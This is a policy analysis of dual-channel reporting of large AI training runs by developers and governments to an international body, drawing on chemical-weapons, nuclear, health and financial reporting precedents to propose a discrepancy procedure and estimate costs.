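Dual-channel reporting suits a private developer that does business in several countries and whose home government is accountable to independent courts. Such a company risks its foreign business by lying, and the courts give it some protection at home if it files honestly. Dual-channel reporting is even more suitable if the developer's chips come from a foreign maker or its data centres are in another country. The developer and government could still collude, but they would have to keep more people quiet for longer, and would have less power over those people.

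Dual-channel reporting is poorly suited to state laboratories, state-owned companies and any run that a secrecy order covers. In these cases, the body should count the two filings as one and give no credit for a match. Offers of leniency would attract nobody, and domestic whistleblowers may not come forward for decades. The body would have to rely on evidence that the state doesn't control, mainly foreign sales records, other countries' intelligence and inspections by people with no interest in the outcome. Even this evidence may be limited if the state refuses inspectors and makes its own chips.

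Many leading developers fall between these extremes, since they are private but sell to their governments. The same company could train a commercial model that its government has no wish to hide and a classified one that both would deny. The body should therefore judge independence for each run instead of giving each country a single grade. It could ask who paid for the run, who owns the site and whether the developer was legally free to report it. A developer under a secrecy order may have to answer the last question falsely, so the body would also need to ask the state, and to treat a refusal as a reason to discount the match.

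## What should the international body do when the filings disagree?

Most discrepancies will be mistakes, but a few will be attempts to hide something. The figures alone rarely show which, so the international body needs a procedure that settles ordinary cases with little effort and gets to the serious ones before the training run ends. No such procedure seems to exist for AI. The best precedent is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which exporting and importing countries declare the same trade and a secretariat compares their totals.

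### How the chemical weapons treaty handles mismatched trade

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses. Triethanolamine, for example, is common in cosmetics. The Convention sorts such chemicals into three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1 and those that industry makes in bulk in Schedule 3. Each year, member countries tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they traded with every other country.

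A "transfer discrepancy" arises when the exporter's and importer's totals for a chemical differ by more than a set weight, which ranges from 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for anything in Schedule 3. The term also covers cases where one country declares a large trade and the other declares nothing.

Every year the OPCW's Technical Secretariat sends each country a letter listing the discrepancies between its declarations and those of other countries. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives an example with fictitious countries. XXX declares that it exported 20 tonnes of triethanolamine to YYY, but YYY declares that it imported 100 tonnes from XXX. ZZZ declares that it exported 40 tonnes to YYY, but YYY declares no imports from ZZZ. YYY's letter lists both discrepancies, with both sides' figures, while the letters to XXX and ZZZ each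 list only the discrepancy involving that country.

The handbook suggests eight steps for the officials who receive a letter:

1. Check that the letter matches what their country declared.
2. Look for patterns in this letter and earlier ones.
3. Recheck their own sums.
4. Compare the figures with customs and licensing records.
5. Ask companies to recheck theirs.
6. Talk to the other country.
7. Look for traders who may not have known that they had to declare.
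8. Report the outcome to the Secretariat.

Countries may skip steps or reorder them. None of the steps has a deadline, though the handbook asks for amendments "as soon as possible".

Officials can answer on a standard reply form, where they choose a cause for each discrepancy, state how much of the difference it explains and enter a new figure if they have one. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* divides the causes by whether the declaration has to change. If officials choose "drafting error", they consent to the Secretariat amending their declaration. If a shipment left in December and arrived in January, both declarations are right, so the Secretariat just deducts the shipment from the discrepancy. Officials who find no error can choose "not identified", which confirms their original figure. Both countries could do this, and then none of the eight steps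 would settle which figure is right.

A case can be closed even though the two declarations still differ. In one of the guidance's examples, country A declares exports of 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical to country B, which declares imports of 20 tonnes. A then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical and corrects its figure to 35, which leaves a gap of 15 tonnes. Because this gap is below 30 tonnes, the Secretariat no longer counts it as a discrepancy, and neither country has to explain it.

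#### How often the declarations disagree

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023. Of the 807 transfers above the thresholds, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 countries (OPCW, 2025). The proportion was almost the same for 2019, at 581 of 817 (71%), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

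These figures don't mean that 70% of the trade is suspicious. The fixed weight limits account for some of the discrepancies, since a 30-tonne difference in a 10,000-tonne trade is only 0.3%. OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that when the Secretariat reviewed the explanations for the 2015 discrepancies, the most common causes were differences in how countries applied the rules and collected their data. Follow-up letters can correct last year's figures without removing those causes, which would explain why the proportion stays so high.

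It is unclear how many cases the follow-up resolves. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 says that the Secretariat continued to pursue discrepancies with members but doesn't say how many were resolved. An international body for AI should publish how many cases it opened and closed each year, what caused them and how long they took, so that outsiders can tell whether the procedure resolves discrepancies or only produces correspondence.

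Members report transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals one by one, and the two sides' reports match much better. Of the 29 transfers that countries declared for 2023, both sides reported 28, and only the receiving country reported the other. Such transfers are rare and officials watch them closely, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But it suggests that the body would have fewer false disputes if it compared individual training runs instead of yearly totals.

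Many of the causes in chemical trade have likely equivalents in AI:

| Cause in chemical trade | Likely equivalent in AI filings | What the body should do |
|---|---|---|
| An official enters kilograms as tonnes | A filer enters the wrong power of ten or number format | Ask for a corrected figure |
| A country declares one chemical as another | The state enters a run under the wrong company | Pair the two stray entries and ask for a corrected name |
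| A country counts the whole weight of a mixture | The state counts all of a site's work as training | Ask for a corrected figure |
| A shipment crosses the new year | A run spans two reporting periods | Reassign the amount, without a correction |
| One country has a stricter cut-off than the treaty requires | One side includes abandoned experiments | Accept both filings and record the difference |
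| An exporter names a transit country as the buyer | The state names the cloud provider as the developer | Ask for a corrected name |

#### Why the model needs changing

In chemical trade, both filers are states. Neither can prosecute the other or revoke its licences, so comparing records is fairly safe for them. Many of their officials also meet regularly. The annual meeting in November 2024 drew 200 participants from 128 member states, and one of the main topics was how to resolve transfer discrepancies (OPCW, 2025).

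A developer is in a weaker position than its own government. If the international body told the two to resolve a discrepancy between themselves, officials could press the company to change an accurate figure. The body therefore has to question the developer and the government separately.

The OPCW's timetable is also too slow for AI, because a training run would normally be over before a comparison of declarations began. Countries declare a year's trade up to 90 days after the year ends, so a shipment in January 2023 might not appear in a declaration until the end of March 2024. In 2024, 26 of the 102 countries that declared their past activities missed the deadline.

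### What nuclear inspectors and health officials do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Many states have signed an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more about their nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access. If a declaration conflicts with other information, the agency normally gives the state a chance to explain before asking to visit a location. It can ask for the visit first if waiting would defeat the purpose, but it can't draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. If the problem remains, the agency's Board of Governors can find that the state has broken its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council.

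When a developer reports a run that its government left out, the international body faces a problem similar to one the World Health Organization (WHO) faces when it hears of an outbreak from a laboratory or a news report before the government reports it. Article 9 of the International Health Regulations allows the WHO to consider such reports but requires it to consult the state concerned before acting on them. Under Article 10, the WHO asks the state to verify the report and offers to help assess the risk. The state must acknowledge the request promptly, even if it hasn't finished investigating. If the state declines the help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

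An AI body could borrow from both agencies. The IAEA's exception would help if someone were about to move chips or delete logs. The WHO's distinction between an acknowledgement and a full answer would prevent a government from staying silent because it is "still checking". If a government refused to cooperate, the body could also inform other states, as the WHO can.

### A sequence for AI training runs

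The procedure below is a proposal that draws on these three models. Its deadlines are untested estimates of how fast a well-staffed office could work.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triage | An entry has no partner, or the two figures differ by more than the tolerated ratio | Software, under published rules | 2 days |
| Private query | Triage doesn't explain the discrepancy | A case officer from another country | Acknowledgement in 1 day, answer in 5 |
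| Corrected filing | A filer admits an error | The filer proposes, the case officer accepts or refuses | 5 days after the answer |
| Documentary evidence | The answers conflict, or the correction doesn't close the gap | Head of verification | 10 days |
| Technical visit | The documents leave a serious question open | The body's director | Starts within 7 days, findings 7 days later |
| Referral to the governing council | The visit doesn't settle the matter, or a party refuses a step or misses its deadline | The director must refer, the council decides | Meeting within 7 days |

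The full sequence takes 38 days if nobody offers a correction and 43 if someone offers one that doesn't close the gap. Large runs typically last two to six months, so the body could finish during most of them if it began early enough, but quarterly filings would often arrive too late for that. Governments could therefore also send a short monthly list of large sites in heavy use, which the body would compare with the runs developers had announced. This would reveal unannounced runs within weeks, and the body could wait for the quarterly filings to check for differences in computation.

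**Triage** removes the innocent patterns in the earlier table. For example, the software could detect that the state and the developer each filed an unmatched run with the same number of chips and the same dates. A discrepancy that remains after triage is not yet grounds for an accusation, since even honest estimates will sometimes fall outside the tolerated ratio. If a state files nothing, the body should open one case about the missing filing rather than one for every run.

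In the private query, the case officer asks each side to recheck its entry without telling it the other's figure. From then on, the developer must keep its computing logs and the state must keep its meter readings. The OPCW gives each discrepancy a code so that officials can discuss it without naming the countries or quantities involved. It also runs a secure system that can relay messages between the countries. These precautions are needed because officials sometimes reply by ordinary email or post and accidentally reveal the other country's classified figures. An AI body should use similar codes and relay every message itself.

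At the documentary step, each side has to support its own account. The developer might send job logs and chip purchase records, and the state might send electricity readings and building permits. If the developer rented its chips, the head of verification could also ask the cloud provider for its bills.

On a technical visit, a few inspectors would count chips, check serial numbers and compare the power supply with the job logs. They wouldn't need to see the model's parameters or training data. It makes sense to ask for documents before sending anyone. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, and errors in declarations sent inspectors to three plants that weren't subject to inspection. In 108 inspections, they recommended that the declarations include more information. These inspections were routine, not prompted by trade discrepancies, but they suggest that many visits will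 mostly uncover poor paperwork.

The director should be able to go straight to a visit if evidence is likely to disappear. Without that exception, a developer hiding a run could use the time before each deadline to move part of it elsewhere.

### Rules for the disputed points

#### Which figure counts while a case is open

The body should not assume that either filing is correct, since either party may have a reason to misreport. Developers could file low figures with little risk if the body always believed them, and a government could exaggerate the runs of a company it disliked if the body always believed states.

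The body still needs a working figure before the case closes. It could use the higher of the two filed figures to decide which reporting duties apply, so that the developer submits full logs and monthly updates for any run that may be above a threshold. The body would then already have the records it needs if the higher figure proves right, though the developer would have lost some staff time if it proves wrong. But the body shouldn't stop a run because of a disputed figure alone.

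Some cases will end without an answer. The body should then keep both figures in its records and mark the run as unresolved.

#### What a government may see of its developer's filing

There is a reasonable case for showing the government everything the company filed. The government is responsible for what happens on its territory, and it can check its records more easily if it knows what to look for. The OPCW includes both figures in its letters for this reason. But a government that wanted to hide the training run would learn exactly what the company had revealed.

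The body could release information to the government in stages. The government would see nothing before it files. During the query, it would learn which site and dates to recheck. If the case reaches the documentary step, it would see the developer's chip count and total computation, because it can't answer a claim it hasn't seen. It shouldn't see technical details of the model, the names of employees who spoke to the body, or any private statement from the developer. The private statement matters most when officials have told the company to leave out a run. The body should tell the developer before each release.

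These limits help much less where domestic law already gives officials the developer's figures. In those countries, the government would have to deposit its own figures first.

#### Protecting developers from retaliation

A government can punish a company for its filing without mentioning it. It can cancel a contract, delay a permit or start a tax investigation, and it may have a good reason to. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic wasn't about reporting, and there is no direct evidence of how a government would treat a company whose filing contradicted its own.

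The simplest way to protect companies that file is to make filing compulsory and routine, because a company is harder to accuse of disloyalty if it had no choice about reporting a run. Treaty members should also write the duty to file into their own law and exempt filings from secrecy offences, except for filings about openly declared military sites.

Hiding the source of a query gives the developer only limited protection. If a government deliberately omitted a site and then receives a question about it, officials will suspect the developer immediately. The body can create some doubt by asking about every large site it knows of, including those it has seen only in satellite images. But if every developer has to file, officials will probably assume that the site's developer did.

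The agreement could therefore require a state to explain to the council any serious action it takes against a developer within a year of a case in which their filings contradicted each other. The council could ask whether the government treats other companies in the same way and whether it had begun the action before the case opened. The rule needs an exception for genuine offences, or a company could use its filings to protect itself from any investigation. The rule would also do little to restrain a government willing to lie to the council, so the company's foreign customers and data centres might protect it better.

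#### Corrections made in good faith

No filer should be penalized for correcting an honest mistake before the body asks about it or during the query. A filer that expects punishment during the query has a strong incentive to defend a wrong number. Once the body has demanded documents, a correction could still reduce a penalty but should no longer rule one out.

A correction should give the cause of the error, the new figure and the evidence for it, and the body should keep the original filing. Requiring evidence prevents a filer from closing a case by adopting the other side's number, which many firms in Ecuador did when the tax authority told them its estimate. A state that changes its figure from 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should be able to point to a meter it misread or a building it missed. If it can't, the body should treat the new figure as copied from the developer's filing.

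The body can accept a correction that raises a developer's figure fairly readily, since it usually brings the developer more duties. The body should look more closely at a reduction that moves a run below a threshold. It should also look closely at a series of corrections that all follow queries, since the filer may be admitting only what the body has already noticed. Protection for honest mistakes should end if the evidence shows that the filer knew its figure was false.

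#### When a powerful state refuses

A state can block a visit by denying inspectors visas, and the body can't force its way in. Referral to the UN Security Council would achieve little against the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers, because both are permanent members and can veto the Council's decisions.

Even a much weaker state can hold out for years. An OPCW team was investigating who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, but throughout 2024 the government refused it access to officials or relevant sites, according to OPCW. The government collapsed that December. OPCW staff collected about 6,000 documents from the places they visited in 2025, and in January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages. At least two of the places visited may be sites Syria should have declared, according to OPCW (2026). It was worth keeping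 the files open, but a body that had to wait for a change of government would learn about a training run long after it mattered.

The agreement should specify some consequences that take effect without a vote when a state refuses to cooperate. Once a deadline passes, the body could tell every member which step the state refused and what evidence prompted the request. It could also stop accepting the state's filings as confirmation, so every training run in the country would need outside evidence. This would burden the state's honest developers, who might then press their government to cooperate.

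Voting rules can also make obstruction harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to request a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. An AI council could use the same rule for technical visits and bar the state concerned from voting. That state could still refuse entry, but it would have to do so openly, because a simple majority of friendly members could not block the visit on its behalf.

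Stronger measures, such as restricting chip sales, would need a decision by the council or by individual governments. They also risk driving the state out of the agreement. Norway kept quiet about Soviet whaling because of this risk. It would be sensible to start with disclosure and add penalties only if the refusal continued. Against a country that makes its own chips and doesn't mind being distrusted, the procedure may produce only a public record of the refusal.

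### A run that the government left out

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces a 90-day run a week before training starts. The run will use 48,000 chips on one campus, with 4,000 in each of twelve buildings. If each chip averages 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The government has to file a monthly list of every site with at least 5,000 chips that was in heavy use that month. Its first list arrives on day 35 of the run, and the campus isn't on it.

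By day 37, the software has found no unmatched government entry with similar dates or a similar number of chips. The case officer asks the government to recheck the campus, without revealing how many chips the developer declared, and separately asks the developer to confirm its entry. The government acknowledges the query on day 38 and has until day 42 to answer.

Suppose officials discover that they treated the twelve buildings on a campus as separate sites because each has its own electricity meter, and that each building fell below the limit of 5,000 chips. The OPCW's guidance gives an example of a similar mistake, in which a country applies a treaty threshold to each company separately and declares 1.2 tonnes of exports, while the importing country adds everything up and declares 2.6. The government sends a correction by day 47, with readings from the twelve meters showing a combined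 load of about 67 megawatts since training began. Because the readings are independent evidence, the body accepts the correction and closes the case without a penalty. It still records that the government initially missed the run, and asks officials to check other campuses for the same error.

Now suppose the government answers that the campus only serves customers. The head of verification asks both sides for documents by day 52. The developer sends logs of a single job running on all 48,000 chips. The government sends meter readings that show the same load at four in the morning as at noon. A steady load fits training better than customer use, which usually rises and falls with the time of day. However, a company could fill the quiet hours with other work. The director orders a visit, which starts by day 59, and the inspectors report by day 66. If they confirm the run and the government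 still won't correct its filing, the council meets by day 73, with 17 days of training left.

The government might instead refuse the inspectors entry on day 59. The director immediately refers the case to the council, which meets by day 66. Every member learns of the refusal, and the body stops giving credit for matches with that government's filings. If officials had cancelled one of the developer's contracts on day 50, they would have to explain that to the council as well.

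Whatever the government answers, the developer should be allowed to continue training unless the run breaks some other rule. The developer declared the run on time, and halting it would penalise the only party that had reported it.

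## How much burden and friction would a second filing add?

Nobody has measured the burden of dual-channel reporting for AI. The closest official figure is for a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, which would have required developers to report only to the US government. The bureau estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying (Federal Register, 2024).

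### What reporting costs companies and governments

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If 15 had reported, each would have spent about 333 hours a year on reporting, or 83 a quarter.

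Much of that time would have gone to matters a dual-channel filing could leave out, such as safety test results and the security of model parameters. The estimate also seems never to have been tested against a real filing, because the rule rested on the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked.

Advance estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. Before American companies began declaring nuclear activities under the Additional Protocol, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 129 of them to spend 3,357 hours a year, an average of 26 each. For 2022, 63 locations reported and spent about 390 hours, an average of 6, according to the bureau's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*. The later figure is also partly an estimate, because the bureau multiplied the number of forms it received by times that a few companies had given in a survey.

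Chemical companies spend far less time on a filing than on an inspection. According to the bureau's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, they spend 3,698 hours a year on declarations and related paperwork, or about 5 hours per item, and 12,117 hours on 21 inspections, or 577 hours each. The inspection figure may be too high, because companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection, which would cover only 211 hours at the bureau's rate of $56.52 an hour, though that is still far more time than a form takes.

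Published accounts of the Hiroshima Process reports don't include the number of hours companies spent on them. Bogen and colleagues heard that the open-ended format could put companies off, because it took time to decide what to include and how to present it. Small companies in particular may lack the staff. But several participants told the OECD that the work had helped them by clarifying roles and improving communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

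The two treaties also cost the US government money. Three full-time employees process the chemical declarations, which costs about $424,000 a year. The nuclear declarations cost $1,087,203 a year, of which $800,000 pays for maintaining and supporting the filing system. By comparison, the 920 hours that all nuclear respondents spend on their forms would be worth about $52,000 at the $56.52 hourly rate.

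These budgets mostly pay for collecting companies' reports, checking them and passing them on. A government that did only this for AI would be copying the companies' filings. To file independently, it would also need people who can find large sites, trace chips and interpret electricity readings, and neither budget shows what such a team would cost.

### A rough estimate

The estimate below assumes that 15 developers in five countries each file four times a year, and that each filing takes the 83 hours implied by the proposed US rule. One in four of these filings leads to a query that takes the developer 40 hours. Each government employs eight technical staff to gather evidence and write its filings, and the international body employs ten people. Staff time costs $150 an hour, because $56.52, a civil servant's pay, is too low for AI engineers and lawyers. Each government and the body also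 spends $800,000 a year on a secure system, as the US government does for nuclear declarations. The staffing levels, query rate and hourly cost are guesses.

| Cost | Calculation | Hours a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' filings | 15 × 4 × 83 hours | 4,980 | $0.75 million |
| Developers' answers to queries | 15 × 40 hours | 600 | $0.09 million |
| States' evidence, filings and answers | 5 × 8 people × 2,000 hours | 80,000 | $12 million |
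| States' secure systems | 5 × $800,000 | | $4 million |
| International body's staff | 10 people × 2,000 hours | 20,000 | $3 million |
| International body's secure system | 1 × $800,000 | | $0.8 million |
| Total | | 105,580 | $20.6 million |

The total cost depends mainly on the size of the state teams. Doubling it adds $12 million, whereas doubling the time a developer spends on each filing adds only $0.75 million. The cost of a second filing therefore depends heavily on whose filing is added. If states already filed from their own evidence, adding developers' filings would cost developers less than $1 million a year in total. If only developers filed, adding independent state filings would cost governments about $16 million.

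Two costs missing from the table could be larger than anything in it. One is delay. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run on 50,000 chips costs $2.4 million a day, so delaying it for nine days would cost more than the whole scheme does in a year. Developers should therefore be able to start training once they have filed, without waiting for the two accounts to match. The proposed US rule worked this way, collecting information without making training depend on approval.

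A second filing would also add to the risk of a leak. The bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a leaked training method would cost a developer $500 million, and an extra copy adds a 1% chance of a leak each year, the expected cost is $5 million a year for that developer alone. This risk adds to the case for leaving training methods out of the filings.

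### Friction that hours leave out

#### Definitions and deadlines

A developer may have to report to several authorities that count computation differently. The proposed US rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, while the EU adds up all the computation behind a model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵. If these count as two runs, both fall below the US threshold, but the EU total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Deadlines differ too. The US rule set fixed quarterly dates, while the EU gives developers two weeks from when they can foresee that their model will qualify.

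*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 report by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found few serious conflicts between the documents that American, European, British and multilateral frameworks required, mainly because the frameworks still said so little about what the documents should contain. Howell and Ifayemi expected conflicts to appear as the rules became more detailed, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds early.

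Treaty reporting suggests that the records a government already holds rarely match what its filing requires. The US Labor Department's list of mines omits abandoned ones, which the Additional Protocol covers. American environmental rules apply to chemical manufacturers but not to companies that process or consume the chemicals, and they set later reporting deadlines than the Convention does. A grid operator's records would probably have similar gaps, for example where one meter serves both a data centre and the factory next door.

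#### Secrecy law

A government may not be able to share the information it collects with an international body. The proposed US rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to disclose business information collected under the Act unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. On a plain reading, the Commerce Department would have needed such a finding, or a new law, to give an international body the figures it collected under the rule.

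Congress did pass new laws for the chemical and nuclear treaties. Both exempt companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the chemical law penalises officials and international inspectors who unlawfully disclose confidential information. The nuclear reporting rules took just over ten years to complete. The United States signed the Additional Protocol in June 1998, the Senate consented to it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the Commerce Department published the final rules in October 2008. AI reporting might move faster if governments considered it urgent, but AI thresholds go out of date in much less than ten years.

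#### Mistrust and missing staff

The nuclear law bars US environmental, mine safety and workplace safety officials from joining an international visit to a private site, probably to reassure companies that admitting one inspector won't get them into trouble with another. An AI developer would have similar worries about tax, competition and copyright authorities. It might also become less willing to talk to officials informally if it knew they were studying its electricity use to check on it. An agreement could limit how officials use this evidence, but a government would be reluctant to ignore a crime it came across.

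Many governments also lack the staff for this work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government examine every leading developer itself at first, but concedes that it probably couldn't keep up continuous examinations of them all as the number of developers grew. A small country with one large data centre would struggle much sooner. It could share a technical team with its neighbours or borrow one from the international body. If it borrowed the body's team, the evidence would still be independent of the developer, but the body should record that its own staff gathered it, so that it doesn't later count the state's filing as outside confirmation.

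### Ways to cut the burden

The least burdensome option is for the developer to fill in one form and an official to sign it too. If that took an official two hours per filing, the 60 filings would take 120 hours a year instead of 80,000. But the official's signature would add no evidence, so it would defeat the purpose of a second filing. Governments under pressure to save money may well drift towards this arrangement, since the paperwork would look the same from outside.

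Other remedies save less and do less damage:

| Remedy | Hours it could save out of 105,580 | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One common form, filled in separately | Part of the developers' 4,980 | Helps, because both sides use the same definitions |
| A higher threshold that halves the number of developers | About 2,800 | Leaves out smaller runs |
| Checking a random quarter of sites each quarter | Up to 60,000 | Weakens it, but keeps the evidence independent |
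| Automated filing | Some typing and correction | Harmless if each side's data comes from its own source |

**A common form** saves less time than it seems to, because most of the work is finding the information. When the bureau let chemical plants with unchanged activities file one page instead of the usual three, it estimated that the time fell only from 5.3 hours to 5.1. Shared definitions would help more. Participants in the Hiroshima Process asked for a common glossary as well as simpler forms.

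A higher threshold would reduce the burden on developers near the current threshold but not on governments. Officials can't tell from outside whether a large site is just above or just below the threshold, so they would still have to watch it. Any computation threshold is also open to the objection Omaar (2024) made to the US proposal in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, that it can miss highly capable models while burdening open-source projects. Raising the threshold would ease the burden on open-source projects but increase the risk of missing highly capable models.

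Random checks offer the largest saving because they reduce the states' work. Every developer would still file, but the body would choose sites at random after each quarter, and officials would gather electricity readings, permits and customs records only for those sites. The body has to draw from a list of sites, not from developers' filings. If it checks a quarter of the sites each time, the site of a hidden run that lasts two quarters has a 44% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.75²). Somebody still has to keep the list of sites complete, so the saving would be smaller than 60,000 hours.

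Automation suits schemes with many filers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Proposes Shift to Electronic Reporting for Certain Nuclear Activities* (2021) reports that the US government expected its proposed electronic filing to leave the burden on industry about the same at first, because companies had to switch systems, and then to reduce it at least modestly. With 60 developer filings a year, an expensive portal would be hard to justify. Automatic meter readings sent from the grid operator to the government would be a better investment, since they would save officials' time and would not pass through the developer.

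### What finance has learned from reporting twice

EU law requires both parties to a derivatives trade to report it, and data repositories then try to match the two reports. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, argues that double-sided reporting hasn't given regulators accurate data and that only one party should report each trade. EFAMA, which represents European fund managers, says reporting and reconciling both sides is fund managers' largest single cost under these rules. The German Banking Industry Committee (2023) pointed to historically low matching rates and feared that stricter rules would burden its members' daily work.

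Regulators now accept part of this complaint. ESMA's *Transaction reporting* (2026) puts the cost of operating three overlapping EU reporting regimes at €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year and lists dual-sided reporting among the causes. ESMA wants to merge the regimes into one framework in which firms "report once". According to LSEG's *Views from the team*, simplification could cut recurring costs by 22% to 24%. None of these figures isolates the cost of the second report, and merging three regimes is a different reform from letting one party report for both parties.

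ESMA had earlier resisted the industry's demands. Markets Media's *Esma Holds Firm on Double-Sided Reporting* quotes Chris Dingley of Abide Financial, who argued that matching both sides' records improves accuracy and lowers overall cost when firms confirm trades with each other. His company sold reporting services, and the trade bodies on the other side of the debate represent firms that pay for them.

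The costs in finance come largely from volume and detail, which AI reporting can avoid. The French fund managers' association AFG (2025) mostly blames the number of fields, which has reached 203 for derivatives, and strict matching rules. An AI body would compare a few fields in a few dozen filings. The poor matching rates are more worrying. Reports often disagree even though both parties have their own record of the trade, and a state wouldn't have its own record of a training run.

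### Would inspections be a better use of the money?

An eight-person government team would cost $2.4 million a year. A chemical weapons inspection in the United States costs the company an average of $11,928 and the government $24,731, or about $36,700 in total, excluding the OPCW's own spending. The team's budget would pay for about 65 such inspections, or six or seven if visits to data centres cost ten times as much.

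Which option catches more false filings depends on how good the state's evidence is. Inspectors in the earlier example caught 20% of concealed runs. Suppose the extra money would raise this to 40%. A state filing that exposes a share *q* of the runs that inspectors miss raises the total to

0.2 + 0.8*q*

which passes 40% when *q* is above a quarter. A government with meter readings and a complete list of sites might manage that. With a copied filing, *q* is zero and inspections are the better buy.

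Another option is to improve the single channel. In the later stages of ARI's plan, two examiners would assess each developer in each area of risk, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This keeps the benefit of comparing two accounts, and both examiners would see the developer's models and practices directly, which a government watching from outside can't do. However, the plan concerns safety practices and would need to be adapted to count computation. Its examiners would also look mainly at what they know a developer has, so both could miss a secret site.

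A more damaging objection than cost is that a second filing adds least where it works best. A government honest and skilled enough to produce a useful filing would probably also let inspectors in, while one that refuses inspectors is also likely to copy the developer's figures or lie. On this view, most of the money spent on dual-channel reporting goes to confirming what the body could have learned from a visit.

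Defenders can reply that inspectors can visit only sites that somebody has already identified, whereas officials who track chips and power use may find one that no developer declared. These officials can also monitor every large site continuously, which a handful of visits a year can't do. The cost is also small compared with what developers spend on training. ARI's plan applies only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, so 15 of them would spend at least $1.5 billion, and the whole scheme would cost at most 1.4% of that.

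The defenders are right about finding sites, but that doesn't require a full state filing on every run. A government with limited money should first build a reliable list of large sites and their electricity use, which inspectors could also use to decide where to go. It should add its own estimates for individual runs only once it has evidence for them. Until then, the international body would learn more from an extra inspection than from a second set of the developer's numbers.
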